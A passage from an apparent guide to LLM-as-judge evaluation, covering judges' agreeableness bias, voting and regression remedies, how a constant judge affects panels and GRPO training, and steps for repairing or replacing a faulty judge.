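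Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, but introduced some bias. The method can't help with a constant judge, because even a million more of its verdicts would not change the estimate obtained from the human labels.

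### Fourteen judges that rarely said "invalid"

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a strong preference for one label across a group of judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Humans labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

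Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. A hypothetical judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of 90.7%, lower than the 92.5% of a program that always answered "valid". Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy is lower than the hypothetical judge's, but its J is higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.21.

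Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of each of six models' feedback was valid. The worst judge's estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. A majority vote of all 14 was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After software repairs reduced that share to 3.5%, the vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

Their first remedy, a minority veto, marks feedback invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. A missing verdict doesn't count as a rejection, so gaps in the data had little effect. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it isn't a general rule.

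The veto also works less well than the small error suggests. It rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback (majority voting rejected 19.2%), and it wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the invalid feedback it accepts and the valid feedback it rejects nearly cancel out, so it would report that about 93.5% is valid. If only half of a model's feedback were valid, the same error rates would lead it to report 82%. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because more than a quarter of it was accepted by all 14 judges.

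Their other remedy, a regression, estimates the judges' error rates. It applies the pass-rate equation above to every pairing of a model with a judge, which gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns (each model's true share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates). But high pass rates can mean either good feedback or lenient judges, and it isn't possible to tell which from the verdicts alone. Without human labels, the regression's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression did as well as the best veto, and with labels for five models' feedback, this average fell to 1.2 points.

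The last comparison makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. Each test used five of the six models for fitting and measured the error on the sixth, so 1.2 points is the average of those single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was false for the biology questions.

### A constant judge on a panel

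A judge that always returns the same verdict can change the voting rule of a whole panel. Suppose three judges vote and a reply passes if at least two of them pass it. If one judge always votes "pass", the reply needs a pass from only one of the other two. If that judge always votes "fail", the reply needs a pass from both of the others.

Suppose each working judge correctly labels 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones, and the judges' errors are independent. This table shows how the panel performs.

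| Panel | Good replies passed (%) | Bad replies failed (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working judges | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.94 |
| Two working judges and a constant "pass" | 99 | 81 | 0.80 |
| Two working judges and a constant "fail" | 81 | 99 | 0.80 |
| One working judge alone | 90 | 90 | 0.80 |

With a constant "pass" judge, the panel lets through 19% of bad replies instead of 2.8%. Its J is the same as that of one working judge, so the company would pay for three judges but separate good replies from bad no better than with one. The two J values are equal at any accuracy a, provided the two working judges are equally accurate on good and bad replies, because a² − (1 − a)² = 2a − 1. If two of the three judges always vote "pass", the panel passes every reply.

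Averaging scores is less fragile than voting. A model that gives every reply the same score adds the same amount to each reply's average and shrinks the differences between replies, but it doesn't change their order. It can still push replies over a fixed pass mark.

### A constant score in training

Constant scores also drop out of training with GRPO. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system with two models, a planner that writes out its reasoning and a fixed executor that uses that reasoning to produce an answer. Half of the planner's reward is for a correct answer, and the other half is the judge's score of the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning helped the executor.

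Let qᵢ be the executor's chance of success with reasoning i, and q₀ its chance with no reasoning. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score c, the expected reward is

½qᵢ + ½c(qᵢ − q₀) = ½(1 + c)qᵢ − ½cq₀.

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The factor ½(1 + c) is positive, so it can't change the order of the rewards, and GRPO removes it almost entirely when it divides by their standard deviation. The planner therefore learns only from the executor's success, as it would without a judge.

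When Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, it almost always returned the same verdict, giving a perfect score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. The system trained with it solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when training rewarded only correct answers and 54.9% with a scoring model trained for the job.

The argument that a nearly constant judge behaves approximately like a constant one can fail when the other rewards are tied. Suppose eight pieces of reasoning help the executor equally and all lead to correct answers, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and the eighth 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if the judge had given it 0. An occasional arbitrary deduction can then steer training, so a nearly constant judge may do more harm than a perfectly constant one.

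### Repair, recalibrate or replace

An evaluator who finds the same label on nearly every input should first check the readout, the software that extracts verdicts from the raw outputs. If the raw outputs contain varied verdicts, the judge may be sound. The evaluator can then fix the software, rescore the saved outputs and repeat the test on the corrected verdicts.

If the outputs really carry one label, the evaluator should next examine the judge's scores or label probabilities on human-labelled cases. A judge whose scores tend to be higher for safe replies than for unsafe ones needs only a new cut-off or another form of calibration. This check also needs enough cases. With 14 unsafe and 100 safe replies, a judge whose scores are unrelated to the labels would reach an AUROC above about 0.64 in 5% of tests, so a result of 0.6 is no reason to keep it. The evaluator should set the cut-off on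 some of the labelled cases and measure recall for each label on the others.

If the scores don't separate the cases, the evaluator should replace the judge. A new prompt or a different model may work, but either one is a new judge and has to pass the whole test on fresh cases. The score used to choose a prompt matters too. When Xu and Chen set their search tool to optimize balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy, the estimated recall on the less common label rose in all four comparisons, though many of the intervals were wide enough to include no change.

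The evaluator also has to discard the old verdicts and any pass rates and rankings based on them. If the judge was part of a panel, the evaluator can recount the saved votes without it and send ties to a person. A model trained on the judge's scores needs a new evaluation. The human labels are still valid and may be enough to answer the original question. For example, if reviewers found 10 unsafe replies in a random sample of 100, the chatbot's unsafe rate is about 10%, give or take 6 points.
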